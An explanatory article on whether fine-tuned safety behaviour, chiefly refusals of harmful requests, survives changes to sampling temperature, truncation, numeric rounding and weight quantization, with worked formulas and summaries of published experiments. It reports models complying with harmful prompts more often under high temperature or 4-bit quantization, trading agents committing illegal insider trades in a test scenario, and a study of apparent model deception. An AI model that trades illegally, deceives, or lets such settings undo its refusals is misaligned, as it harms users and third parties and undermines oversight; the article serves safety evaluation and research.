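# Whether aligned behaviour survives changes to the inference procedure after fine-tuning

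## What does fine-tuning fix, and what does the inference procedure still decide?

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers first set by training on an enormous body of text and then adjust in a shorter phase called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning produces much of what people expect of an "aligned" model, such as refusing to help with a crime, avoiding stereotypes and writing answers that people like. To produce an answer, someone must also choose a rule for drawing words from the model's probabilities, a number format for the arithmetic and, often, a method for speeding up the work. Together these choices form the inference procedure, which is everything besides the weights and the prompt that determines how the model produces an output. A developer may test a model under one procedure while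 the company that serves it uses another, so behaviour that held in the test may not hold in use.

### From scores to words

Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

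A sampler then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Other samplers draw at random, usually after dividing every score by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Sampling settings can change how often a model refuses without changing its weights. Suppose an answer can open in only two ways, with a refusal (90%) or with compliance (10%), so the odds of refusal are 9 to 1. Dividing the model's scores by a temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T. At temperature 0.5 they become 81 to 1, and the refusal gets 98.8%. At temperature 2 they fall to 3 to 1, and the refusal gets 75%. Truncation can remove an opening entirely. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens,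 top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and both discard the rest. Applied to the original probabilities, top-p at 0.9 removes the compliant opening, because the refusal alone reaches 90%.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning usually runs in stages, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard ones. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example answers and raises the probability of each next token in them. Preference tuning works on whole responses. It uses pairs of answers in which people or an automated judge prefer one to the other, and makes the preferred kind more likely. In the classic version, developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences, have the language model write answers, and use reinforcement learning to adjust its weights towards answers that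 score well. Developers now also run reinforcement learning with automatic checks in place of the reward model, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

Fine-tuning can change a model's next-token probabilities substantially at only a small share of positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared these probabilities in a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They barely changed at more than 83% of token positions under one training recipe, and at more than 98% under a more constrained one. The shifts were largest, on average, near the start of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning altered far more positions. When the original model chose a small fraction of the tokens in the tuned model's answers, accuracy fell back to the original level. These were reasoning tasks, so the result applies to refusals only by analogy,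 but it suggests why a sampler that changes few tokens might still affect aligned behaviour.

Training also uses samplers. Reinforcement learning needs one because the model learns from its own answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one run in which the developers drew 16 outputs per question at temperature 1. Supervised and preference tuning often use answers sampled from another model. For the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think, the developers had another model write up to 16 answers to each of a set of coding prompts, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). They built preference pairs by taking the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

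The sampling settings used to generate training data affect the tuned model's weights. In one experiment, *OPD Before RL* (2026) raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and top-p from 0.8 to 0.95 for the model that wrote the example answers. The model tuned on those answers then spread its probabilities more widely, though its reward early in reinforcement learning hardly differed (0.709 against 0.711). *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports a related effect within reinforcement learning, where the choice of a fixed sampling temperature trades accuracy against coverage.

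Sampling settings also sometimes differ between training and testing. *EchoRL* (2026) trains on answers sampled at temperature 1.0 and evaluates at 0.6. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) trains at 0.7 and evaluates with greedy decoding.

### The deployed policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a probability distribution over possible responses. A model's weights determine this distribution only in combination with an inference procedure. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that the same weights at temperature T define a different distribution over whole responses, which reduces to the model's original one at T = 1. The deployed policy, which is the only kind users interact with, is the distribution over outputs that results from a set of weights and one inference procedure.

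Inference procedures alter the deployed policy in different ways. Temperature and truncation reshape each next-token distribution without changing the scores it is computed from. Quantization rounds the weights so they can be stored with fewer bits to save memory, which changes the scores before sampling. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. In the exact form, the acceptance rule reproduces the large model's own distribution, so the procedure should change only the speed.

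A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked text and fills in tokens over several denoising steps, in any order. In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) list the controls this adds: how many tokens the model commits per step, which positions it commits first (the remasking strategy), and how long a block it works on at a time. The model predicts tokens in the same step without conditioning them on one another, so halving the number of steps means it chooses more tokens without taking the others in that step into account. Diffusion image generators also work over many steps, starting from noise, and a user can change the number of steps or the rule for taking them.

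Even a single training run can involve two policies, because reinforcement learning systems typically generate answers with one piece of software and compute weight updates with another. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that weights optimised for the software that computes updates may not be optimal for the software that generates answers. They call the resulting loss the deployment gap.

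A behaviour is invariant if it stays the same, within a stated margin, across a stated set of inference procedures. This doesn't guarantee that it will stay the same under other procedures, or that other behaviours will. A model's refusal rate could stay within two percentage points at every temperature from 0 to 1 but fall outside that margin under 4-bit quantization, or the model could keep its refusals and become more biased.

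### Why identical runs can differ

The same prompt often gives different answers under greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding does not sample randomly. This happens because computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a result, using the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, a little over half the distance from 1 to 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1.0 first, the result rounds back to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 then also rounds back to 1.0, so the total is 1.0.

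A model's scores are computed with very long sums of this kind. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software on the graphics processor splits the sums differently for different batch sizes. Willison (2025), quoting an analysis from the company Thinking Machines Lab, notes that batch size varies with the load on the server, so the rounding for the same prompt differs at different times of day. Engineers can remove the effect with routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server built on them.

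*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compares 32,640 greedy token choices by a small model when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed 62 times (0.19%), and each time the top two scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Processing the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the changes. The paper's separate comparison of number formats on one type of processor found 320 changes in BF16, 45 in the finer 16-bit format FP16, and none in the 32-bit format FP32.

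One changed token can change everything after it. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" was narrowly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. They ran a reasoning model with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, but the BF16 variation is still large for a method reputed to be deterministic.

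### Three senses of survival

When someone reports that a behaviour survived a new inference procedure, they may mean that its average rate stayed the same, that each prompt still gets the same decision, or that the whole distribution over outputs is unchanged. Most published comparisons establish only that the average rate stayed the same.

A change to the inference procedure can alter which harmful prompts a model refuses without altering its refusal rate. For example, if a model answers only prompts 1 to 10 out of 100 under the old procedure and only prompts 91 to 100 under the new one, its refusal rate is 90% both times. But its behaviour has changed on 20 prompts, and it now answers ten that it used to refuse. If those ten are more dangerous than the ten it used to answer, the model has become less safe even though its refusal rate is the same.

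Real models show the same pattern. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven question-answering and language benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the original model's, even though as many as 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The switches largely cancel because the gap between a model's top two options tends to be smaller when it is wrong. Rounding therefore changes wrong answers more often than right ones, and some of the changed answers become correct.

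In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested refusals by giving 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts changed label at least once across the 20 settings. Average compliance did not rise with temperature. It was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, possibly because the text had become less coherent. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between nominally identical runs. Rounding caused some of these changes and the judge model caused others. For one of the tested models, Larsen attributes at least 9 of 81 such changes to the judge alone.

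The flip rate, meaning the share of prompts whose safety label changes, needs a baseline because labels can differ by chance. If a model refuses a prompt 70% of the time, two independent runs under the same procedure will disagree 42% of the time. An unchanged output distribution keeps each prompt's refusal probability the same, and therefore the average refusal rate, but two single runs can still receive different labels. Conversely, a model might refuse a prompt every time under both procedures but word its refusals quite differently, so its decision would stay the same while its output distribution changed.

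### How far can a behaviour move?

The distance between two output distributions puts a ceiling on any change in behaviour. The usual measure is the total variation distance. For distributions P and Q over possible answers y,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

which is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Let f be any score between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Then the average scores under P and Q differ by at most TV(P, Q). Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use a general form of the inequality, in which the limit is twice the largest absolute value of f times the distance. Subtracting ½ from a 0-to-1 score leaves the difference between the averages alone and brings that largest value down to ½, which gives the simpler version.

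If a new inference procedure moves the output distribution for a prompt by 0.03 in total variation distance, the refusal rate on that prompt can change by at most three percentage points. The same limit applies to bias or any other score measured from 0 to 1. A large distance doesn't necessarily change these scores, because the difference may be entirely harmless rewording.

Small differences per token can add up over a long answer. Suppose that at every step the two procedures' next-token distributions are within ε of each other in total variation distance. We can then pair the two random draws so that they agree with probability at least 1 − ε, and after T tokens the two texts still match with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. The distance between the distributions over whole answers is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which never exceeds Tε. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 9.5% after 100 tokens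 and 63% after 1,000.

Li and colleagues also bound the total variation using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergences at each token add up, and the total variation is at most the square root of half their sum, so this upper bound grows with the square root of the length. In their example of 4,096 tokens with a divergence of at most 0.0001 each, the bound is about 0.45, while the first method gives no useful bound.

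Averages over tokens can be misleading because they can hide large differences at single tokens. During reinforcement learning of the multimodal model in *LongCat-Next* (2026), the probabilities that the sampling and training software gave a token typically differed by around 0.001. But in some sequences, a single token had a probability above 0.4 in one and as low as 0.01 in the other, a difference several hundred times the typical one.

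For refusals, the position of a per-token difference matters as well as its size, because the first few tokens largely determine whether the whole answer is a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) and others discuss this pattern as "shallow alignment", and some developers try to train it away. If the first ten tokens determine whether the model refuses, only the differences at those ten positions count towards the ceiling. At 0.001 each, they can change the refusal rate by at most one percentage point, however long the answer is. This limit does not apply to greedy decoding, where a rounding error in the last digit can be enough to turn a refusal into compliance if the top two scores are nearly tied at one of those positions.

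## How does temperature change refusals and other trained behaviour?

Many services let users set the temperature, so a model tested at one value will often run at another. Raising the temperature has no consistent effect on trained behaviour. In published experiments, it has made models refuse less, made them comply less, or had little effect. The mathematics of preference tuning partly explains why the results differ.

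### What temperature does to a preference-tuned model

Preference tuning by reinforcement learning usually has two goals. The model should write answers y that earn a high reward r(y), and it should stay close to the reference model p_ref, which is the model as it stood before this stage. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ p_ref).

The first term is the average reward and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The same expression can be rewritten as

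−β KL(π ‖ π\*) + a constant, with π\*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the ideal policy is π\*. *ETS* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier instead.

Applying temperature T to whole answers means raising each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1. The ideal policy becomes

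π_T(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1/T) exp(r(y)/(βT)).

Temperature therefore rescales both the reference model's habits and the learned reward. For two answers a and b, the logarithm of the odds is

log[π_T(a)/π_T(b)] = (1/T) × {log[p_ref(a)/p_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β}.

Dividing by T cannot change the sign of the part in braces. So if a is more probable than b at one temperature, it is more probable at every temperature, and the ratio of a's probability to b's grows as the temperature falls.

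Lowering the sampling temperature strengthens both the reward's effect and the reference model's existing tendencies, while training harder on the reward strengthens only the reward's effect. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 20% of the time, and preference tuning raises this to 40%. Halving β would double the reward's effect and raise the refusal rate to 64%. Halving the temperature would lower the rate from 40% to 31%, because it also strengthens the reference model's tendency to comply. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) treats these as two separate controls, with one exponent on the reference model and another on the reward. Changing the sampling temperature scales both exponents by the same factor.

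Real training only approximates the ideal policy, so the formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

### One token at a time

Ordinary samplers apply temperature to each next-token distribution rather than to whole answers. Because they rescale at every step, the probability of an answer becomes π(y)^(1/T) divided by the product of the rescaling factors, each of which depends on the text so far. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that per-token and whole-answer temperature agree only if this product is the same for every possible answer, which is rarely true.

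Lowering the temperature can raise or lower the refusal rate, depending on whether it is applied to whole answers or to each token. Refusals tend to follow a set wording, while compliant answers vary. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model opens with a refusal 40% of the time and then always continues in the same way. The other 60% of the time it opens by complying, then picks one of ten equally likely continuations. Each compliant answer has a probability of only 6%, so the refusal is the most probable single answer. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers therefore raises the refusal rate to 82%. Applying it to each token lowers the rate to 31%, because only the probabilities of the two openings matter and the compliant opening is more likely.

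*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes how sharpening the distribution over whole answers generally favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations, while a low token temperature favours tokens with many less likely ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, constructs two-token texts for which the two methods favour different first tokens.

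Rescaling over whole answers would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text, so systems can only approximate it. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes one approximation, Power-SMC, which uses a set of candidate texts called particles. Most deployed models instead rescale one token at a time. For them, the odds formula is exact when a single token determines the behaviour, which is often nearly true of refusals.

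### Refusal as a choice between two options

The simplest model of a refusal is a single choice between refusing and complying. The table shows how the probability of refusal changes with temperature for three prompts with different starting probabilities.

| Refusal probability at T = 1 | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.955 | 0.909 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.692 | 0.567 | 0.551 |
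| 0.40 | 0 | 0.308 | 0.433 | 0.449 |

Lowering the temperature makes the majority response more likely, whether or not it is safe. A model that refuses a prompt 40% of the time at temperature 1 never refuses it under greedy decoding.

An average over many prompts can therefore rise or fall as temperature increases. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful prompts have a refusal probability of 0.99 at temperature 1, and the other 10 have a probability of 0.4. The same formula applies to every prompt, but the refusal rate rises from 90% under greedy decoding to 93.1% at temperature 1, then falls to 86.3% at temperature 2.

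Sampling repeatedly makes a rare response more likely to appear at least once. If a model complies with a prompt 1% of the time at temperature 1, the chance of at least one compliant answer in ten independent samples is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. At temperature 2, the chance per sample rises to 9.1%, and the chance over ten samples rises to 62%.

A refusal takes several tokens, and the sampler can depart from the usual wording at any of them. If four tokens in a row each have a probability of 0.99, the model completes the sequence 96% of the time at temperature 1 but only 68% of the time at temperature 2. A response with different wording may still be a refusal, since there are many ways to decline.

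### Refusals at high temperature

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often models still refuse at temperatures from 1 to 2. They gave 2,650 prompts to seven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. About half the prompts called for a refusal and half for an answer. For every prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten responses at each temperature. Three judge models classified each response as a refusal or not by majority vote.

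On average, 91.9% of the refusals given under greedy decoding persisted at temperature 2, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across combinations of model and prompt set. These figures count incoherent text as a lost refusal, so a lost refusal doesn't always mean that the model complied. They also include refusals of harmless prompts, which may be desirable to lose.

The paper also gives results for Llama 3.1 8B at the intermediate temperatures. The figures in brackets are what the two-option formula predicts from the rate at temperature 1.

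| Prompt set | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 99.7% | 98.6% (98.0%) | 92.0% (94.9%) |
| XSTest | 99.1% | 97.6% (95.7%) | 92.4% (91.1%) |
| WildJailbreak | 98.5% | 97.5% (94.2%) | 92.1% (89.0%) |

The predictions are within about three points of the measurements. Some of that agreement is luck, since the calculation assumes the same refusal probability for every prompt in a set and ignores truncation. Still, the agreement suggests that the formula gets the rough size of the effect right.

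Lost refusals seem to be concentrated in certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each sample, 57% of prompts would lose it at least once in ten samples. Howard and colleagues found a coherent non-refusal among the ten samples for 14.5% to 38.2% of refused prompts, depending on the model. Part of the gap is because the 8.1% includes incoherent text. The rest suggests that some prompts lose their refusals easily, while many almost never do.

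Larger models did not consistently keep more of their refusals. On WildJailbreak, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 kept 84.0%, the lowest figure for any model, while the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 kept 93.0%. However, Qwen3.5 ran with top-p at 0.8, which removes more of the unlikely openings than the 0.95 used for Qwen3.8. The three Gemma 4 models make a fairer comparison because they shared the same truncation settings. On WildJailbreak, the smallest, the E2B, kept 93.2% of its refusals, the mid-sized E4B 86.3% and the largest, the 12B, 94.9%.

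Truncation also determines whether high temperatures are usable. In a pilot with Llama's default top-p of 0.9, an automatic detector flagged 70.5% of outputs as degenerate text at temperature 1.5 and almost all at temperature 2. The researchers switched Llama to p-less sampling, a truncation method that keeps text coherent at high temperature. Without suitable truncation, a test might record fewer harmful answers from a model only because its output had become incoherent.

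When a model gave a harmless answer under greedy decoding, it rarely gave a harmful one when sampled at temperature 2. The judges labelled between 0.7% and 1.4% of those samples harmful.

### Keeping the greedy refusal

Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which uses greedy decoding to determine whether the model refuses and the high temperature for everything else. The system starts writing a greedy answer and compares it with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the system discards it and samples a new answer at the chosen temperature. If the text keeps matching, the user receives the greedy refusal.

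At temperature 2, this raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. It increased the typical waiting time by 2.2% to 4.3% for prompts the model did not refuse. At least 98.1% of those prompts still received ordinary high-temperature samples.

A short check is enough because refusals usually begin the same way. On the harmful JailbreakBench prompts, 87 of the 91 greedy refusals by Qwen2.5 7B began with "I'm sorry, but I". A simple classifier could also predict a greedy refusal from the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt. At temperature 2, 43% of the samples for prompts refused under greedy decoding diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those samples were still refusals in different words, and the rest no longer matched a known refusal opening.

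The method preserves greedy decoding's mistakes as well as its correct responses. The gate adds no protection when a model complies with a dangerous request under greedy decoding, and it also preserves greedy decoding's refusals of harmless requests.

### Refusals between temperature 0 and 1

Larsen's study of harmful prompts covers the lower range. The table shows its flip rates across five random seeds at each temperature.

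| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The average rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Most of the increase comes at low temperatures, and Qwen 3 barely changes above 0.3.

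To separate the judge's inconsistency from the models' at temperature 0, Larsen compared the five greedy responses to each prompt. All five were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1 and gave different labels to identical responses for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. The judge therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips, and about 51 if it was equally inconsistent on the remaining prompts. The same estimate for Llama is only one or two flips.

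The measured instability also depends on the choice of labels. Over all 20 settings, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label. Counting partial help as compliance reduces this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal reduces it to 11.4%. More than half of the unstable prompts therefore switched only between partial help and refusal.

Responses varied most on prompts where the model was closest to evenly split between complying and refusing, as the two-option formula predicts. The model complied with requests for copyrighted text 45.9% of the time, and for 89.3% of those prompts, no single label applied to at least 16 of the 20 responses. None of the 15 self-harm prompts fell below that threshold.

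Some apparently rare lapses are the model's usual response. Larsen found at least one compliant answer for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt. The median number of draws needed to get one was two, so in about half of these cases the model complied at least half the time. Greedy decoding would make many of those answers more consistent but no safer.

This may also explain why average compliance was lowest at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that the responses had become less coherent, which is plausible because the experiment used no truncation. But a higher temperature should also produce more refusals on prompts that a model usually answers, as in the example where the refusal rate rose from 90% to 93.1%. Either effect could lower compliance while flips became more common. Counting refusals separately for the prompts that each model answered under greedy decoding would help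 distinguish the two effects.

### A choice about insider trading

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans tested whether models acting as trading agents would commit illegal insider trading, using a scenario that Scheurer and colleagues published in 2024. They ran seven models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each and no top-p truncation.

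Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B made essentially no illegal trades at any temperature. DeepSeek V3.1's rate of illegal trading rose from 5.3% at temperature 0 to a peak of 53.3% at 0.6, then declined. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% to about 30% at temperatures of 0.7 and above, and over half of that increase came by 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2 24B traded illegally in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often as the temperature rose.

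The two-option formula explains the direction of most of these changes. As the temperature rises, the model's less common choice should become more common, whether that is making the trade or avoiding it. If the odds are extreme enough, temperature changes below 1 have no visible effect.

The formula also roughly fits the shape of Qwen3's curve. Starting from 30% at temperature 0.7, it gives 12% at 0.3 and 36% at 1, while the reported pattern implies at least 16% and about 30%. These gaps are within the range of differences between repeated sets of 300 runs at a fixed temperature, which was 3 to 10 percentage points.

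DeepSeek's curve doesn't fit a two-option choice, in which the less likely option becomes more common as the temperature rises and never falls back. Mistral's curve has the right slope but the wrong starting point, since greedy decoding should produce the same choice in nearly every run. Both curves probably fail to fit because an agent's decision depends on more than one token. The agent may write some analysis before acting, so temperature can change which considerations affect the final choice. Even at temperature 0, small rounding differences can lead to different analyses and decisions in two runs.

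In this scenario, details such as names, formatting and wording had a larger influence than temperature. When Libert and colleagues changed them at a fixed temperature of 0.7, DeepSeek's violation rate varied by 70.7 percentage points and Qwen3's by 48.7. The three models with no violations remained at zero throughout. They may have a robust disposition against insider trading or may have learned to recognise a published test, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

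### Models that someone has fine-tuned again

Companies often fine-tune an aligned model further for their own purposes, which can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, checked whether temperature matters more after such training. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two general instruction datasets, repeating each run with five random seeds. They then gave each resulting model 440 unsafe requests at temperatures 0 and 0.7 and measured the share it fulfilled.

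The Llama-based models always fulfilled more requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0. The difference was small, and the ranges across the five seeds overlapped considerably, so a researcher who trained only one model might have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models.

The training seed could matter more than the temperature. After four rounds of training on one dataset, a Llama-based model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of requests at temperature 0.7, depending only on the seed.

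The two-option formula applies to each prompt separately: a higher temperature should make the majority response to that prompt less common. Average compliance can therefore rise, as it did for the Llama models, even when a model already fulfils most requests. Sampling produces some refusals on requests that the model fulfils under greedy decoding, and some compliance on requests that it refuses under greedy decoding. If the model almost always complies with the first group and is nearly undecided on the second, average compliance goes up. For the Mistral-based models, the two changes may have cancelled out, or both may have been tiny.

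The formula is therefore compatible with both results, but using it to predict either would have required the probabilities for individual prompts. The sampler also limited the effect of temperature. The researchers used min-p truncation at 0.1, which removes any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one, so an opening token with a 1% chance against a 99% alternative never appears.

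### Where temperature made little difference

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, studied a behaviour that they interpret as deception. They told models who can contact whom in a group, then asked whether one person can reach another through the chain. One score measures how often a model wrongly says that a broken chain is complete, yet answers correctly when asked about a shorter part of it with the same gap. Another measures whether the model leans towards finding or denying a connection. They concede that the first score alone can't distinguish deception from difficulty with long chains.

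For OpenAI models on ten-person questions, both scores stayed largely the same from temperature 0 to 1. The questions call for a one-word answer, yes or no, so they are close to a two-option choice. The paper also reports that strong models gave nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no" answers to rephrased versions of a question. Lowering the temperature has little effect on a model that is already this certain at temperature 1, so the formula predicts a flat result. The test covers only one level of difficulty, and less certain models could behave differently.

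In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two opinions after seeing what a group of other AI agents supported. The probability of choosing the first opinion followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the size of its majority. For Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, the curves at temperatures 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 nearly coincided on all three opinion pairs they checked.

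This looks like a clear failure of the two-option formula. Under that formula, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 should divide the log-odds by five and make the S-curve much shallower, but the curve's steepness hardly changed.

The experiment's design offers an explanation. The researchers renamed the agents at random and shuffled the list for every query, so no two prompts were quite the same. If the model's answer to any particular list was almost certain, the curve mainly shows how often these random changes altered the answer. Temperatures up to 0.5 would then have little effect, particularly because the sampler also used a top-p of 0.95, which removes the less likely opinion whenever the other has a probability of at least 95%. At temperatures near 1, answers to the same list might begin to vary and the curve could become shallower.

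## Does quantization weaken safety and preference tuning?

Quantization rounds a model's weights, so unlike temperature, it changes the scores the model computes. Storing each weight in 8 bits has had little effect on refusals and bias in most published tests. At 4 bits the results range from no change to the loss of most refusals, and below 3 bits large losses are common.

### How operators quantize a model

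Developers usually release weights in a 16-bit format. An 8-bit integer format (INT8) allows 256 values, and a 4-bit one (INT4) allows only 16. Quantization software divides the weights into groups, often of 64 or 128, and spreads the allowed values across the range of each group. If the weights in a group run from −0.08 to 0.07, the allowed values at 4 bits are 0.01 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.005. For the same group, the largest rounding error is about 0.0003 at 8 bits and 0.011 at 3 bits.

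One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the group above also contained a weight of 0.67, its range and the gaps between allowed values would both be five times as wide. Smaller groups limit how many weights this affects, but each group needs its own stored scale, which takes up memory.

The simplest quantization method rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. AWQ identifies the weights that matter most to the output and rescales them so that rounding distorts them less. NF4 is a 4-bit format whose 16 values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF files, which can store different parts of a model with different numbers of bits.

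All of these methods round only the weights. Some operators also round the activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing text, or the key-value cache, which stores results from earlier tokens for reuse.

GPTQ and AWQ need calibration data, a small sample of text that the software runs through the model to see which errors matter. The choice of sample can have a large effect. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) made two 4-bit GPTQ versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version calibrated on Wikipedia text scored 53.1% on MedQA, a four-option medical exam, almost the same as the original model. The version calibrated on 128 MedQA training questions scored 26.9%, which is close to guessing.

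The bit width in a file's name can also be misleading. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, divided the size of each model by its number of weights and found that two "3-bit" GGUF versions used 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight. Some components stay at higher precision, so two files with the same label can differ considerably in how much their weights are rounded.

### Refusals at four bits

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest drops in refusal rate. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. He measured refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and quality partly with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality scores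 held steady or rose.

| Model | 4-bit method | Change in refusals (points) | Change in BERTScore (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | −61.8 | +8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | −68.2 | +8.5 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | −55.5 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −22.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | −20.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −15.9 | −1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −12.3 | −0.3 |

Microsoft released Phi-2 without preference tuning, so its loss is weak evidence of how well such tuning survives quantization. Both 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which are not in the table, refused less often and also declined in quality, so an ordinary quality check would detect the problem.

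The effect on refusal rates depended heavily on the quantization method. Across the same six models, scored using the judge model, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points with the 4-bit GGUF format Q4_K_M, but by as much as 56.8 points with AWQ and 51.4 with GPTQ.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) is more reassuring about AWQ. Prasad and Pal tested nine models from six families at three precisions and six temperatures, and used six judge models to label about 322,000 responses. In seven of the nine models, 4-bit AWQ left the rate of successful attacks the same or lowered it. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which was the least safe model before quantization. Its rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Quantization and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

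These two results conflict less than they seem to, because a model that stops refusing may give a useless answer, which isn't a successful attack. The choice of models probably matters too, since Kadadekar's worst result came from a model with only 1 billion parameters.

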